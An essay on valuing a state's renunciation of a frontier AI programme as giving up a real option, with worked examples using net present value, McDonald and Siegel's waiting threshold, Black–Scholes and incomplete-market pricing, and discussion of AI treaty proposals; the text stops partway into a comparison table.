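# Real options theory applied to renouncing strategic technology programmes

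## Renunciation as giving up an option

Real options theory is a set of methods for valuing the right to decide later. It grew out of the pricing of financial contracts in the 1970s, and researchers have since applied it to R&D projects, energy investments and entry into foreign markets. For example, a building plot can be worth more to a firm than the profit from building on it today, because the firm can wait to see whether rents rise.

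A state that considers giving up a strategic technology holds something like an option. Renunciation here means a binding commitment by a state not to start, continue or resume a given programme, which takes away a right that a later government might have wanted to use. Sweden and Switzerland both kept the question of nuclear weapons open for years before they gave up their plans. The same question now arises for a frontier AI programme, meaning a state's effort to develop AI systems under its own control that are as capable as the best in the world. It is unclear what the right to start such a programme is worth, and how much of that value anyone can estimate.

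### Options on shares and on projects

A financial option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell an asset at a price fixed in advance, on or before a set date. Suppose a share trades at 100 today and will trade at either 130 or 80 in a year, and an option lets its holder buy it for 100 at that time. If the share rises, the holder uses, or "exercises", the option and gains 30. If it falls, the holder lets the option expire and loses only the price paid for it.

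In *Real Options*, a survey of the field, Çetinkaya and Thiele (2014) set out the standard argument for the fair price of such a contract. An investor who buys 0.6 of a share for 60 and borrows 48 of that, at zero interest for simplicity, will have 30 at the end of the year if the share rises and nothing if it falls, the same payoffs as the option. The investor has put in 12 of their own money, so the option must also cost 12, whatever the probability of a rise. Otherwise, someone could make a riskless profit from the difference.

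A real option is the right, without the obligation, to make a future decision about a real project, such as starting, delaying, expanding or abandoning it. The idea comes from the economist Stewart Myers, who was trying to explain why firms do not borrow as much as they can. Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, split the market value of a firm into the assets it already has and its opportunities for future investment. Because the firm can decline those opportunities, each one is a call option (a right to buy) on a real asset, and the exercise price is the investment needed to acquire it. The journal version, *Determinants of corporate borrowing* (1977), includes the phrase "real options" in its abstract, and researchers usually date the field from its publication.

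The main real options allow a firm to defer a project until it knows more, build it in stages and stop between them, expand or shrink a plant, switch suppliers, or abandon the business and sell what is left. *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management* (Trigeorgis and Reuer, 2017) lists these and adds the option to grow, where a small early investment opens the way to a larger one. Neither Trigeorgis and Reuer nor Çetinkaya and Thiele list resuming a stopped project separately, though this option matters a good deal to a state under a treaty. It resembles deferral, except that the state must first recover its freedom to act and may have lost the staff and equipment by then.

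Trigeorgis and Reuer also warn against calling every possibility an option. The holder needs some real claim on the opportunity, which often comes from earlier investment or from knowledge that others lack. Any sovereign state has the legal right to build a frontier AI system, but a state with no engineers, no chips and no prospect of getting them has little more than that right, so it gives up little by renouncing such systems.

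### A programme that costs 100

The ordinary test of an investment is its net present value (NPV), which is expected benefits minus costs, all discounted to today, for a decision taken now or never. If Cₜ is the net cash flow in year t, E[Cₜ] its expected value and r the discount rate, then

NPV = Σ E[Cₜ] / (1 + r)ᵗ

summed over the life of the project. The rule is to go ahead if the total is zero or more. Çetinkaya and Thiele point out its main weakness, which is the assumption that managers never revise a decision once they have taken it.

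Suppose a state is considering a programme that costs 100. Next year it will learn whether the finished programme is worth 150 or 30, with equal probability. If the state must decide today, committing means paying 100 for something worth 90 on average, so the NPV, ignoring discounting, is −10 and the state should refuse. If it can decide next year, it will build only if the programme turns out to be worth 150. It then has a one-half chance of gaining 50 and otherwise gains nothing, so the right to decide next year is worth 25.

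Suppose that other governments ask this state to renounce the programme. Its finance ministry calculates an NPV of −10 and advises that the state would be giving up something it does not want. If the state follows that advice and signs without compensation, it gives up an option worth 25. Compensation could be money, restraint by rivals, access to foreign chips or a share in a joint project.

The figure of 25 rests on assumptions that a real ministry would have to defend. The news has to arrive before the decision, and the state must still be able to build for 100 at that point. If a rival's success would make the programme worthless by next year, the right to wait is worth nothing and the state loses nothing by renouncing. It also loses nothing if the treaty lasts only one year and leaves the terms of building unchanged, because it would have spent that year waiting anyway. Unlike the price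 of the share option, the figure also depends on the odds, because there is no market in national AI programmes from which to assemble a matching portfolio. If the chance of the good outcome is one in four, the right is worth 12.5.

Another assumption is that the state will act on good news. Myers studied why firms might not. A firm with risky debt invests only if the asset is worth more than the investment and the promised repayment together, since its shareholders would otherwise pay for a gain that goes to the creditors. If the example includes a debt of 60, due after the decision, the shareholders would have to spend 100 to keep 90 in the good case. They would let the opportunity pass, so an option worth 25 becomes worthless. Governments have no shareholders, but a ministry that has to fund a programme whose benefits go to others may behave similarly.

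### The inputs for a national programme

Çetinkaya and Thiele reproduce a table that matches the inputs of a share option to those of a firm's project. The table below extends the comparison to a state. The last row, the cost of waiting, comes from their discussion of projects that pay out to their existing owners.

| Input | Option on a share | Option on a firm's project | Option on a national frontier AI programme |
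|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying value | Current share price | Present value of expected cash flows | Present value of the economic gains, security and independence that the finished programme would bring |
| Exercise price | Price fixed in the contract | Investment cost | Cost of chips, data centres, power, staff and repeated training runs |
| Volatility (σ) | How widely the share price moves | How widely the project's value moves | How widely the programme's worth may move as AI advances or stalls |
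| Time to expiry | Date in the contract | Time until the opportunity vanishes | Time until a rival's lead or a lack of chips closes the way |
| Discount rate | Risk-free interest rate | Risk-free interest rate | The rate the government applies to public projects |
| Cost of waiting | Dividends that go to shareholders only | Income lost until the project runs | Benefits lost in each year without the programme, and ground lost to rivals |

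An NPV calculation leaves out volatility. If the programme's average worth stays at 90 and its cost at 100, but the range narrows from 150 or 30 to 130 or 50, the value of the right to decide next year falls from 25 to 15. If the range narrows again, to 95 or 85, the right is worth nothing, since the state would not build in either case. The NPV is −10 all three times. A forecast that gives only the expected benefit of a national programme therefore cannot be used to price its renunciation, however accurate it is.

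A share option has an exercise price fixed by contract, whereas the cost of reaching the AI frontier has been rising. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) project that the leading computing cluster will cost about $20.6 billion in 2028, against $3 billion in 2025, though they caution that the method behind such figures is unreliable. They conclude that no mid-sized state could sustain a frontier programme alone, short of something like a war economy. If they are right, such a state holds an option it is very unlikely to exercise, and should ask for only modest compensation for giving it up. However, they are arguing for a shared project, which gives them a reason to stress how hopeless a national one would be. A cheaper way of training models would also change the option's value.

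Trigeorgis and Reuer note that a real option may have no clear end date and may lapse without warning when a rival enters the market. Several firms can hold the same opportunity, and one firm's investment may make it less valuable to the others, whereas a share option does not lapse because another investor exercises his. A state's right to build a frontier system seems much closer to an opportunity that rivals also hold and that may lapse when one of them acts.

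Much of the underlying value has no price, and some of it may be negative, because an advanced AI programme could do great harm at home or abroad. The option's calculated value still never falls below zero, since the holder can always decline to build. This is reassuring only if the holder would actually decline when it should.

### Building, joining and leaving

Talks about restraint involve three separate rights. One is the option to build the programme, which the worked example uses. A state holds this option before any treaty exists and exercises it by paying the cost of construction.

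A state outside an existing treaty also holds an option to join later. It exercises that option by accession, the act of becoming bound, and the main thing it gives up is the option to build. Waiting preserves both options but can leave the state worse off if members treat outsiders badly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), that would restrict non-members' access to the most advanced AI chips. A state that refused to sign would keep its right to build but lose much of the means to do so.

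A state gains the option to leave the treaty and resume the programme only once it has joined. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period of four months, roughly as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. A state with no facilities would still have to build them, hire staff and train a model after its notice expired.

A state that renounces a programme therefore gives up the value of the option to build, less the value of the option to withdraw and resume. Suppose the state in the example may withdraw next year, once it knows what the programme is worth, but the loss of staff and equipment has by then raised the cost from 100 to 130. The right to resume is worth 10, half of a gain of 20, so by signing the state has given up 15 of the original 25. If dismantling under the treaty raised the cost to 150 or more, the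 state would give up the whole 25, even if the treaty allowed withdrawal.

### What a state would promise

Proposals for restraint differ in how much of the option to build they would remove. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest full draft. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would have prohibited the training of models already in use in 2025. The agreement would also restrict research towards more capable systems, but states could keep using existing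 AI.

Another proposal would restrict hardware. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* calls for a halt to the production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories would make chips fit only for running approved models, and the older chips would be phased out. This would limit the option to leave and resume, because a state that withdrew after ten years would regain its legal freedom but have few chips to train with.

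In a milder bargain, a state would forgo a national laboratory and rely on a shared project. Abecassis and colleagues describe a project that pools computing power, staff and data, but they do not ask its members to renounce their own programmes. They say that acting now "preserves option value", because the pooled investment would be useful even if AI progress stalled. Members would be paying to keep the option of reaching the frontier, which is the opposite of renouncing it.

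By late November 2026 no state appears to have accepted any of these bargains, though a little-noticed undertaking could exist. Scher and colleagues wrote a year earlier that the political will was missing. In September 2026 world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the calls and asked for practical solutions. The San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed in November, protects the supply chains on which AI depends. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes measures against theft, smuggling and economic coercion but mentions no promise to forgo frontier development.

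Days later, at their summit in Shenzhen, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports the US Treasury Secretary as saying that competition between the two countries would continue regardless. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider understanding on AI safety, but guardrails fall short of a promise not to build. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* recounts that Washington tightened its export controls on AI chips the same week. Such controls raise China's exercise price without its consent, and China has not sold its option or received anything in return.

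### The kinds of evidence

No AI bargain has been completed, so the evidence has to come from theory and from other technologies. Pricing theory can establish what a state would need to know to value its right to build, and how far that value depends on the state's own attitude to risk when no market trades anything similar. Staged decision models break a programme into steps and show which guesses most affect the result, but they cannot make those guesses more accurate. Models of competition add the rivals that the worked example left out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does this for the race to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Under stated assumptions, such models can show whether a rival raises or lowers the value of waiting, but not by how much.

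Experience in defence acquisition can show whether officials are able to use these valuations, and with what data. The Swedish and Swiss archives are the most direct evidence on the decision itself, because they hold the cost studies and arguments of two governments that eventually gave up plans for nuclear weapons. Two cases are too few to show how often governments use their rights to join a treaty late or leave it, but the larger record of late accessions and withdrawals can. That record seldom shows what the rights were worth to the governments.

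## What waiting is worth when a decision cannot be undone

Economists studied the value of waiting in decisions about natural areas before they applied it to factories. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied projects that destroy something irreplaceable before anyone knows its worth. They showed that a government that expects to learn more should not go ahead merely because the average benefits exceed the average costs. It should also count what it could gain by deciding later, which economists call quasi-option value.

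The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* illustrates the value of waiting with a forest that a government can either preserve or clear for farming. The return from farming is certain, but the forest may or may not hold valuable genetic information. Preserving the forest for now and clearing it later yields 140 in total. Preserving it for good yields 320 if the information is there and 60 if it is not. A government that waits to find out can clear the forest if the information is absent, and so get 140 instead of 60. A promise to preserve the forest forever, which resembles permanently renouncing a technology, removes that option.

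Strictly, quasi-option value is the expected gain from waiting minus the expected gain from the better of today's two commitments, building or renouncing. In the earlier example, where renouncing was the better commitment, quasi-option value and option value are both 25. They differ when building now is already worthwhile. If the programme still costs 100 but will be worth either 170 or 50, building now gains 10 on average and waiting gains 35. A state that builds now instead of waiting therefore loses 25 on average, the quasi-option value, while a state that renounces loses 35, the option value.

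Waiting is valuable only if it brings new information soon enough. *Real Options Analysis*, a briefing note from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), compares an expected return of €25 million from investing now with €37.5 million for an investor who first waits for an uncertain event to pass. At a discount rate of 7%, the larger sum is worth €30.6 million today if the wait lasts three years, but only about €22 million if it lasts eight. The two options break even at about six years. A state that expects to know within three years whether a frontier AI programme is worthwhile has a much stronger case for waiting than one that expects the question to stay open for a decade.

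Few researchers have measured quasi-option value in real decisions. The OECD describes work on tropical forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary problems of valuation, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. The same may well be true of AI programmes, whose basic benefits are at least as hard to estimate.

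### A value that keeps moving

In the examples so far, all the news arrives on one date. McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) deals with the more realistic case in which news keeps arriving and the holder can invest at any time. It begins with a government that plans a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can reverse a decision to postpone the canal, but it cannot repair the wetland once the canal is built, so it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin. The paper, published in a journal in 1986, calculates that margin. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) gives the standard version of the model, which Çetinkaya and Thiele restate.

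Let V be what the finished programme would be worth if the state built it today, and I the cost of building it, which the state pays all at once and cannot recover. V follows geometric Brownian motion, the process that financial economists often use for share prices:

dV = (r − δ)V dt + σV dz

Over a short time dt, V changes by a steady trend plus a random shock dz, which averages zero. The volatility σ sets the size of the shocks. The discount rate is r, and δ is the yearly loss from not having the programme, as a share of V. If V is 80 and δ is 4%, the state loses 3.2 in benefits each year without the programme. The trend is r − δ because the owner of a finished programme earns a total return of r, with δ as yearly benefits and the rest as growth in value.

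The state should build as soon as V reaches a threshold, V*:

V* = Iβ / (β − 1)

Until then, the right to build is worth

F = (V* − I)(V / V*)^β

where

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

The first part of F, V* − I, is the state's gain at the moment it builds. The second part, (V/V*)^β, is today's value of receiving 1 at that moment, allowing for the delay and the chance that the moment never comes. β depends on r, δ and σ, and is above 1 if δ is positive. Greater volatility brings β closer to 1, which raises the threshold, while a higher δ raises β and lowers the threshold towards the cost of building.

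A hypothetical programme costs 100 and would be worth 80 today, so the NPV of building it now is −20. With r and δ both at 4% and σ at 20%, which is McDonald and Siegel's figure for the yearly volatility of the stock market, β is exactly 2. The state should not build until the programme is worth 200, twice its cost, but the right to build is worth 100 × (80/200)², or 16, today.

The state should wait for the threshold even if V rises to 150. Building at that point would gain 50, which satisfies the NPV rule, but it would use up the right to build, which is worth about 56, so the state would lose about 6. McDonald and Siegel's rule of thumb is that if the value has no expected trend and σ² equals the discount rate, the holder should wait until the project is worth double its cost.

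The table below repeats the calculation with a higher volatility, a higher cost of delay, and both. The last column gives the chance that the state ever builds, if the programme's value follows the assumed process.

| Volatility (σ) | Yearly loss from delay (δ) | β | Threshold V* | Value of the right, F | Chance of ever building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 2.00 | 200 | 16 | 40% |
| 40% | 4% | 1.37 | 373 | 33 | 21% |
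| 20% | 12% | 5.37 | 123 | 2 | 12% |
| 40% | 12% | 2.22 | 182 | 13 | 19% |

### The price of renouncing for good, and for ten years

F is the least that the state should accept for permanently renouncing the programme. Doubling the volatility roughly doubles F, just as a wider range of outcomes raised the option's value in the earlier example. But it lowers the chance that the state will ever build from 40% to 21%. An observer who valued the right to build by the chance that the state would use it would therefore wrongly conclude that uncertainty makes the right less valuable.

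By contrast, raising the cost of delay, δ, from 4% to 12% cuts the price of renunciation from 16 to about 2. V is 80 in both cases, so a higher δ means that more of the 80 consists of benefits in the next few years, which a state that is still waiting will miss. A common argument for national AI programmes is that every year without one is costly. That is a reason to build now if building is already worthwhile, but if it is not yet worthwhile, a high cost of delay means that the right to build later is worth little and the state should be willing to sell it cheaply.

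The effect of the discount rate depends on what else changes with it. A higher interest rate makes an ordinary share option more valuable, because the standard calculation holds the dividend fixed. McDonald and Siegel instead hold the expected growth of the project's value fixed, and find that a higher rate makes the right to invest less valuable. If r rises to 8% in the first row of the table, F falls from 16 to 10 under their assumption but rises to 25 if δ stays at 4%. A finance ministry that tests its valuation with a higher discount rate therefore has to state whether it is holding expected growth or δ fixed.

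McDonald and Siegel also allow for an opportunity that suddenly becomes worthless, for example because someone else brings out a better or cheaper product. If the chance of this is the same each year, you add it to the discount rate. With a 10% chance each year and no expected growth in V otherwise, the 16 in the first row falls to about 7.

These figures are for permanent renunciation, and a state can lose far less by making a temporary promise. If the state in the first row renounces for ten years and can then build on unchanged terms, it loses less than 1 of the 16, because it had only about a 9% chance of reaching the threshold in that time. If the cost of building has meanwhile risen to 130, as in the earlier example of withdrawal, it loses about 4. Nearly all the value of the right therefore lies in the distant future, and the loss from a moratorium depends heavily on the condition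 the state is in when the moratorium ends.

More uncertainty can sometimes make the option to wait worth less. McDonald and Siegel cite work by Brock, Rothschild and Stiglitz on projects whose value can hit a floor and stay there. If the floor is close to the present value, greater volatility can lower the option's value because it makes losing the opportunity more likely. McDonald and Siegel add that more uncertainty can also lower the option's value for investors who dislike risk, if the project does well when the rest of the economy does. The table assumes that the state does not dislike risk, and a state without market prices to guide it would have to judge how far that assumption holds.

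### When building is the step that cannot be undone

In the formula, building is irreversible only because the state cannot get its money back. Building in the Everglades also destroys something, and a frontier AI programme might do the same on a larger scale. Renouncing the programme can be hard to undo as well, if the engineers emigrate and the firms close. The OECD finds two similar kinds of irreversibility in climate policy. A government that is unsure whether it will regret sinking money into cutting emissions has a reason to delay, but it also has a reason to act sooner if it may come to regret warming it can no longer stop.

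The risk of losing an AI capability for good is a reason to delay signing a permanent treaty, while the risk of lasting harm is a reason to delay building. Suppose a programme costs 100, and has a three-in-four chance of being worth 200 and a one-in-four chance of doing 100 of irreparable harm instead. Building at once has an expected gain of 25. If the state can find out next year whether the programme is dangerous, and builds only if it is safe, it expects to gain 75. The state loses nothing by agreeing to a one-year moratorium, because it would wait that year anyway, but permanent renunciation gives up the expected gain of 75.

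Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, develop the case for learning first. In their model, each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to go back. The damage grows with the technology's capability. Society learns by watching, and each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. A sector should switch when

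yearly gain from switching > chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to go back × discounted loss if unable to go back

Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which the technology has a 20% initial chance of being disastrous, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If it is disastrous, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors that have adopted the technology would then be unable to switch back to the old one, and damage would range from one to five times a sector's output. With the old technology growing at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years.

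Their condition also gives the date when each sector should switch. Where the damage would be three times output, for example, 20 years without a disaster would lower the chance that the new technology is disastrous from 20% to about 8%. Switching then would bring a yearly gain of 13% of the old technology's output, against an expected loss of 44%, so the sector should wait until about year 35.

If the new technology grows at 3.8% instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption partly because the possible damage also grows faster, and partly because most of the benefits lie far ahead, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. When the damage would be smaller than the technology's benefits, faster growth calls for faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms which bear only part of the damage switch too early. A state whose programme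 could harm other countries would have a similar incentive to hurry.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models firms deciding when to install AI and reaches a related result with no disaster in the model. Faster expected progress can make a firm delay full deployment, because better systems are coming and little of what it installs today may carry over to them. This effect can disappear if the firm learns a great deal from running a system now.

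How people learn is also the weak point in Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for restraint. They assume that news of a disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors have switched. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows how much this assumption matters. If regulators discover harms only by seeing AI in use, faster adoption reveals the harms sooner, and the case for speed is stronger if adoption is reversible. Pindyck drew a similar distinction for construction projects, using nuclear power plants in the 1980s as his example. A firm that waits can see how the prices of labour and materials change, but it learns how much work a plant needs only by building it.

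If the danger in the programme above becomes visible only in use, waiting a year reveals nothing, and the state must choose between an expected gain of 25 and nothing. If it could switch the system off before any harm was done, building would be worth 50. A trial that cost 10 and revealed the danger safely would be better still, with an expected gain of 65. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recommend a similar policy in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, where a regulator first decides whether an algorithm needs a restricted trial and then uses the results to release or withdraw it. A trial helps only if the danger appears on a small scale, which is doubtful for harms that depend on millions of users or on capabilities that only the largest systems have.

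In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that can expand a technology but never shrink it, and that learns both by expanding and by waiting. The firm gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, and it may know things that the regulator does not. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the technology may expand in each period and revising the cap as news arrives. This holds whatever the firm knows and however far its interests diverge from society's. Under their assumptions, the cap is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later without committing to it in advance.

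By analogy, a treaty might do better to cap the size of training runs and revise the cap each year than to ban them permanently. But the proof relies on a regulator with authority over the firm, and no one has such authority over states. Koh and Sanguanmoo also do not say where the limit should be. With hindsight, they judge that the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because further scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

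A pause can also make later development safer, if researchers use the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory whose planned path carries a 75% cumulative risk. Each month of safety research removes about 8.6% of the risk still ahead, while the month of waiting adds very little risk. A twelve-month pause therefore lowers the total to 40%. The inputs are illustrative, and the benefit depends on the assumed pace of safety research. If that research achieved almost nothing, the pause would only extend the time in which existing systems could do harm.

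### One holder and a known process

All of these valuations assume knowledge that a government would not have. The state in McDonald and Siegel's model always knows what the finished programme would be worth, how volatile that value is and how fast it tends to grow. It is uncertain only about the next shock. A government considering a frontier AI programme cannot observe V, and it cannot estimate σ from past experience because there are too few national programmes to compare. It can put several values of σ into the formula, as the table does, and report the range. With a δ of 4%, volatilities of 20% and 40% give a range of 16 to 33, which still assumes that the programme is worth 80.

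Geometric Brownian motion may also be the wrong process for V. It assumes that V moves in small steps and always stays above zero, but a single technical result could halve or double the value of a national programme, and a dangerous programme may be worth less than nothing. McDonald and Siegel do relax the assumption of a fixed cost, and find that the state should then wait until the ratio of value to cost reaches a threshold. The volatility of this ratio is what matters, and it is lower when value and cost move together. If each has a volatility of 40% and their correlation is 0.8, the ratio has a volatility of only about 25%. Since a rise in the capability of the best systems tends to raise both the value and the cost of matching them, a state that considered only the volatility of value would probably overvalue its option.

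The assumption of a single decision-maker is a deeper problem for a study of renunciation. In this theory, the holders of an option can always ignore it, so giving it up can never benefit them. But a government may want to bind itself because it distrusts its successors or because its promise would persuade another state to hold back, and the formula doesn't account for either motive.

McDonald and Siegel's model also assumes that nobody else can use up the holder's right. It can represent a rival only as a higher δ or as a yearly chance that the opportunity disappears, and both are fixed in advance, whatever the holder decides. But a rival state would watch what the first state did, and might speed up or slow down in response to its renunciation.

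## Valuing an option that no market prices

McDonald and Siegel's formula treats the programme's present worth and its volatility as known. For an option on a share, the stock exchange provides the share's price and a place to trade it. Because people can trade the share, the option has a single price, regardless of how likely they think the share is to rise or how much they dislike risk.

### One price for every holder

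The programme in the first worked example costs 100 and will be worth either 150 or 30 next year, so the right to decide next year pays 50 or nothing. Imagine a share that trades at 78 today and will also be worth 150 or 30, always matching the programme. With interest at zero, anyone can copy the right in three steps, as with the share option earlier:

1. Between the good and bad cases, the payoff of the right differs by 50 and the share price by 120. The copier therefore buys 50/120, or five-twelfths, of a share for 32.5.
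2. In the bad case this holding will be worth 12.5, while the right pays nothing. The copier therefore borrows 12.5 today, to repay next year.
3. In the good case the holding will be worth 62.5, which leaves 50 after the loan. In the bad case nothing is left.

The copier has put in 20 of their own money, so the right must also cost 20. Even a gambler has no reason to pay 21 when the copy costs 20. A nervous holder has no reason to sell the right for 19, because they can do the opposite trades, collect 20 today and use the right to cover whatever they owe next year. The price also no longer depends on the odds, which changed the right's value when there was no share to trade.

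A quicker method gives the same figure. It finds the weight q on the good case that makes the share's average payoff equal to its price. Here 150q + 30(1 − q) = 78, so q is 0.4. Applying that weight to the right's payoff of 50 gives 0.4 × 50 = 20. Çetinkaya and Thiele call such weights risk-neutral probabilities, and pricing with them is called risk-neutral pricing. The weights are not forecasts of how likely each case is. If the true odds are even, the share will be worth 90 on average, and investors earn the 12 above its price for bearing the risk.

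The Black–Scholes formula of 1973 does the same for a share whose price moves continuously. The copier adjusts the holding and the loan at every moment, and the right to buy the share for K at time T costs

C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

where

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

S is the share price today, r the risk-free interest rate and σ the volatility. N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d. Someone copying the option holds N(d₁) shares and borrows the amount in the second term. The formula does not include the share's expected growth or anyone's attitude to risk.

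### When there is nothing to trade

If only cash is available and not the share, the argument rules out very few prices. At a price of zero, the buyer would get a chance of receiving 50 for nothing. At 50 or more, the seller could not lose. Any price in between is possible, and the argument gives no reason to prefer 20 to 40. Economists call a market incomplete when its traded assets cannot reproduce every payoff.

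A share that tracks only part of the risk narrows the range of possible values for the right. Suppose the imagined share still trades at 78, but the programme also needs a technical success unrelated to the stock market. The right now pays 50 only if the share rises and the state's engineers succeed. The portfolio that costs 20 pays at least as much in every case, so no one should pay more than 20 for the right. The lower limit remains zero, because the engineers may fail even if the share rises.

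Dixit and Pindyck say that option pricing requires a matching portfolio. They expect one to exist for most commodities, but doubt that one exists for research ventures with unpredictable results. *Reality Check for Real Options* notes that the method suits energy projects, where futures contracts and leases with fixed terms are common. Even for these projects, Smith and McCardle (1998) find in *Valuing Oil Properties* that the owner of an oil field can hedge the oil price with futures, but not what the reservoir will produce.

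A national frontier AI programme is much harder to value from market prices than an oil field. Part of its value is economic, like a firm's profits, but the rest is security and autonomy, and no one trades claims on those. The state cannot sell the programme abroad without losing the control it was paying for, and it cannot build a portfolio that pays out when its own security deteriorates. After renouncing the programme, it could buy shares in foreign AI firms to recover some of the economic gain if AI became more valuable, but the shares would not help if a foreign supplier cut off its access.

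The size of the programme is another obstacle. Arnold and Shockley (2010) explain in *Real Options Analysis and the Assumptions of Corporate Finance* that managers can use market prices to value a project only if it is too small to change those prices or the economy's total consumption. A frontier programme that succeeded as its supporters hope might change both, and today's prices would then be a poor guide to its value.

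### Borrowing a volatility from shares

A ministry that needs a figure for σ may still look to the stock market. Borison's 2003 draft of *Real Options Analysis: Where Are the Emperor's Clothes?* tests this approach on an undeveloped gas field. A firm can develop the field now for $175 million, or pay $20 million for the right to do so in two years. Newfield, a listed gas producer, has 12 times the field's proven reserves, so the field is valued at one-twelfth of Newfield's market value, or $157 million. With Newfield's volatility of about 25%, the Black–Scholes value of the right is $19 million.

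The calculation is easy, but Newfield's shareholders own many fields and do not bear the risks particular to this one. Borison similarly objects to valuing a textile mill from the share prices of other mills, because the mill may lose value when its competitors do well.

Both problems apply to AI. A chip maker's shares tend to rise with demand for chips, but that demand also raises the cost of building a national programme, so the shares may track the exercise price as much as the underlying value. A leading AI firm's shares rise when its lead widens, which could make a foreign state's programme less valuable commercially and more valuable for security. Large listed firms also have other businesses whose performance has little to do with frontier AI.

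Debt also distorts the figure. Copeland and Antikarov (2005), in *Real Options: Meeting the Georgetown Challenge*, say that the relevant volatility is that of the project's value without borrowing. If safe debt finances half of a firm's value, a share volatility of 40% means a volatility of about 20% for the business. In the earlier formula, that correction cuts the price of permanent renunciation from 33 to 16.

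Private laboratories have no daily share price. Their valuations change when they raise money or employees sell shares, so any falls in between go unrecorded, and a laboratory in difficulty may put off raising money at a lower price. Volatility calculated from these valuations is therefore probably too low. New investors may also have the right to get their money back first, in which case the price they pay overstates the value of everyone else's shares.

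These proxies would measure how much investors revise their expectations of AI profits, along with general stock market swings. A ministry could use them to estimate a rough range for the commercial part of σ. They would not measure the chance that the ministry's own engineers succeed, the value of independence, or the risk that another government cuts off chip supplies.

### Market prices for some risks and judgement for others

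*Valuing Risky Projects* (Smith and Nau, 1995) combines option pricing with decision analysis, which values a choice using the decision-maker's own probabilities and preferences. It shows that the two methods agree when analysts apply both correctly. When markets price only some of the risks, the analyst uses market prices for those and judgement for the rest.

In the example with the engineers, the share price implies a weight of 0.4 on the good case. If the ministry puts the chance of technical success at three in four, and is neutral towards that risk, the right is worth 0.4 × 0.75 × 50 = 15. A colleague who puts the chance at one in two would value the right at 10, but would still have to use the 0.4 because it comes from the share price.

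If no relevant market exists, *Much Ado About Options* (Smith, 1999) recommends discounting the expected value at the risk-free rate, with no adjustment for risk. In the original example, that gives 25. This method is reasonable for a firm whose shareholders own small stakes in many companies, since the failure of one drug or one well hardly affects them. Citizens cannot spread their exposure this way, because they have only one state to protect them.

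Smith's *Fisher Separation and Project Valuation in Partially Complete Markets* shows that, when markets cover only some risks, an investor can value a project without also planning all their saving and spending only if their preferences meet certain conditions. A ministry that values an AI programme separately from the rest of the budget makes a similar assumption about the state, which is less plausible for larger programmes.

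A state has to estimate most of the important risks by judgement rather than from market prices. Smith and Nau's method would still help with the costs, since markets price electricity, interest rates and currencies. For the other risks, the method is close to ordinary decision analysis, and the result depends on the probabilities the ministry assigns.

### Letting the project stand in for the missing share

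Copeland and Antikarov propose a way to use option pricing when no traded share matches the project. The analyst first estimates the project's present value as if managers had no flexibility, and uses it in place of the share price, on the grounds that nothing tracks a project better than the project itself. The analyst then estimates the volatility of that value, maps the later decisions and prices the option as though investors could trade the project, an assumption Copeland and Antikarov call the marketed asset disclaimer.

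In the example, a ministry that estimates the programme's present value at 78 calculates an option value of 20, as before. An estimate of 90 gives 25, and an estimate of 102 gives 30. The option's value is still calculated by copying its payoffs, but no trades enforce the result because no one can buy five-twelfths of the programme at the ministry's estimate. An optimistic ministry will therefore not lose money to a better-informed trader.

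Borison's main objection is that the results can agree with each other and still be wrong by market standards. The method treats a coin toss, a listed share and a gas field alike, even though the market already prices the share and part of the risk in the gas field. He values the gas field in five ways:

| Approach | Source of the inputs | Value of the right to wait ($m) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
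| Listed firm as a twin | Newfield's shares | 19 | Neither |
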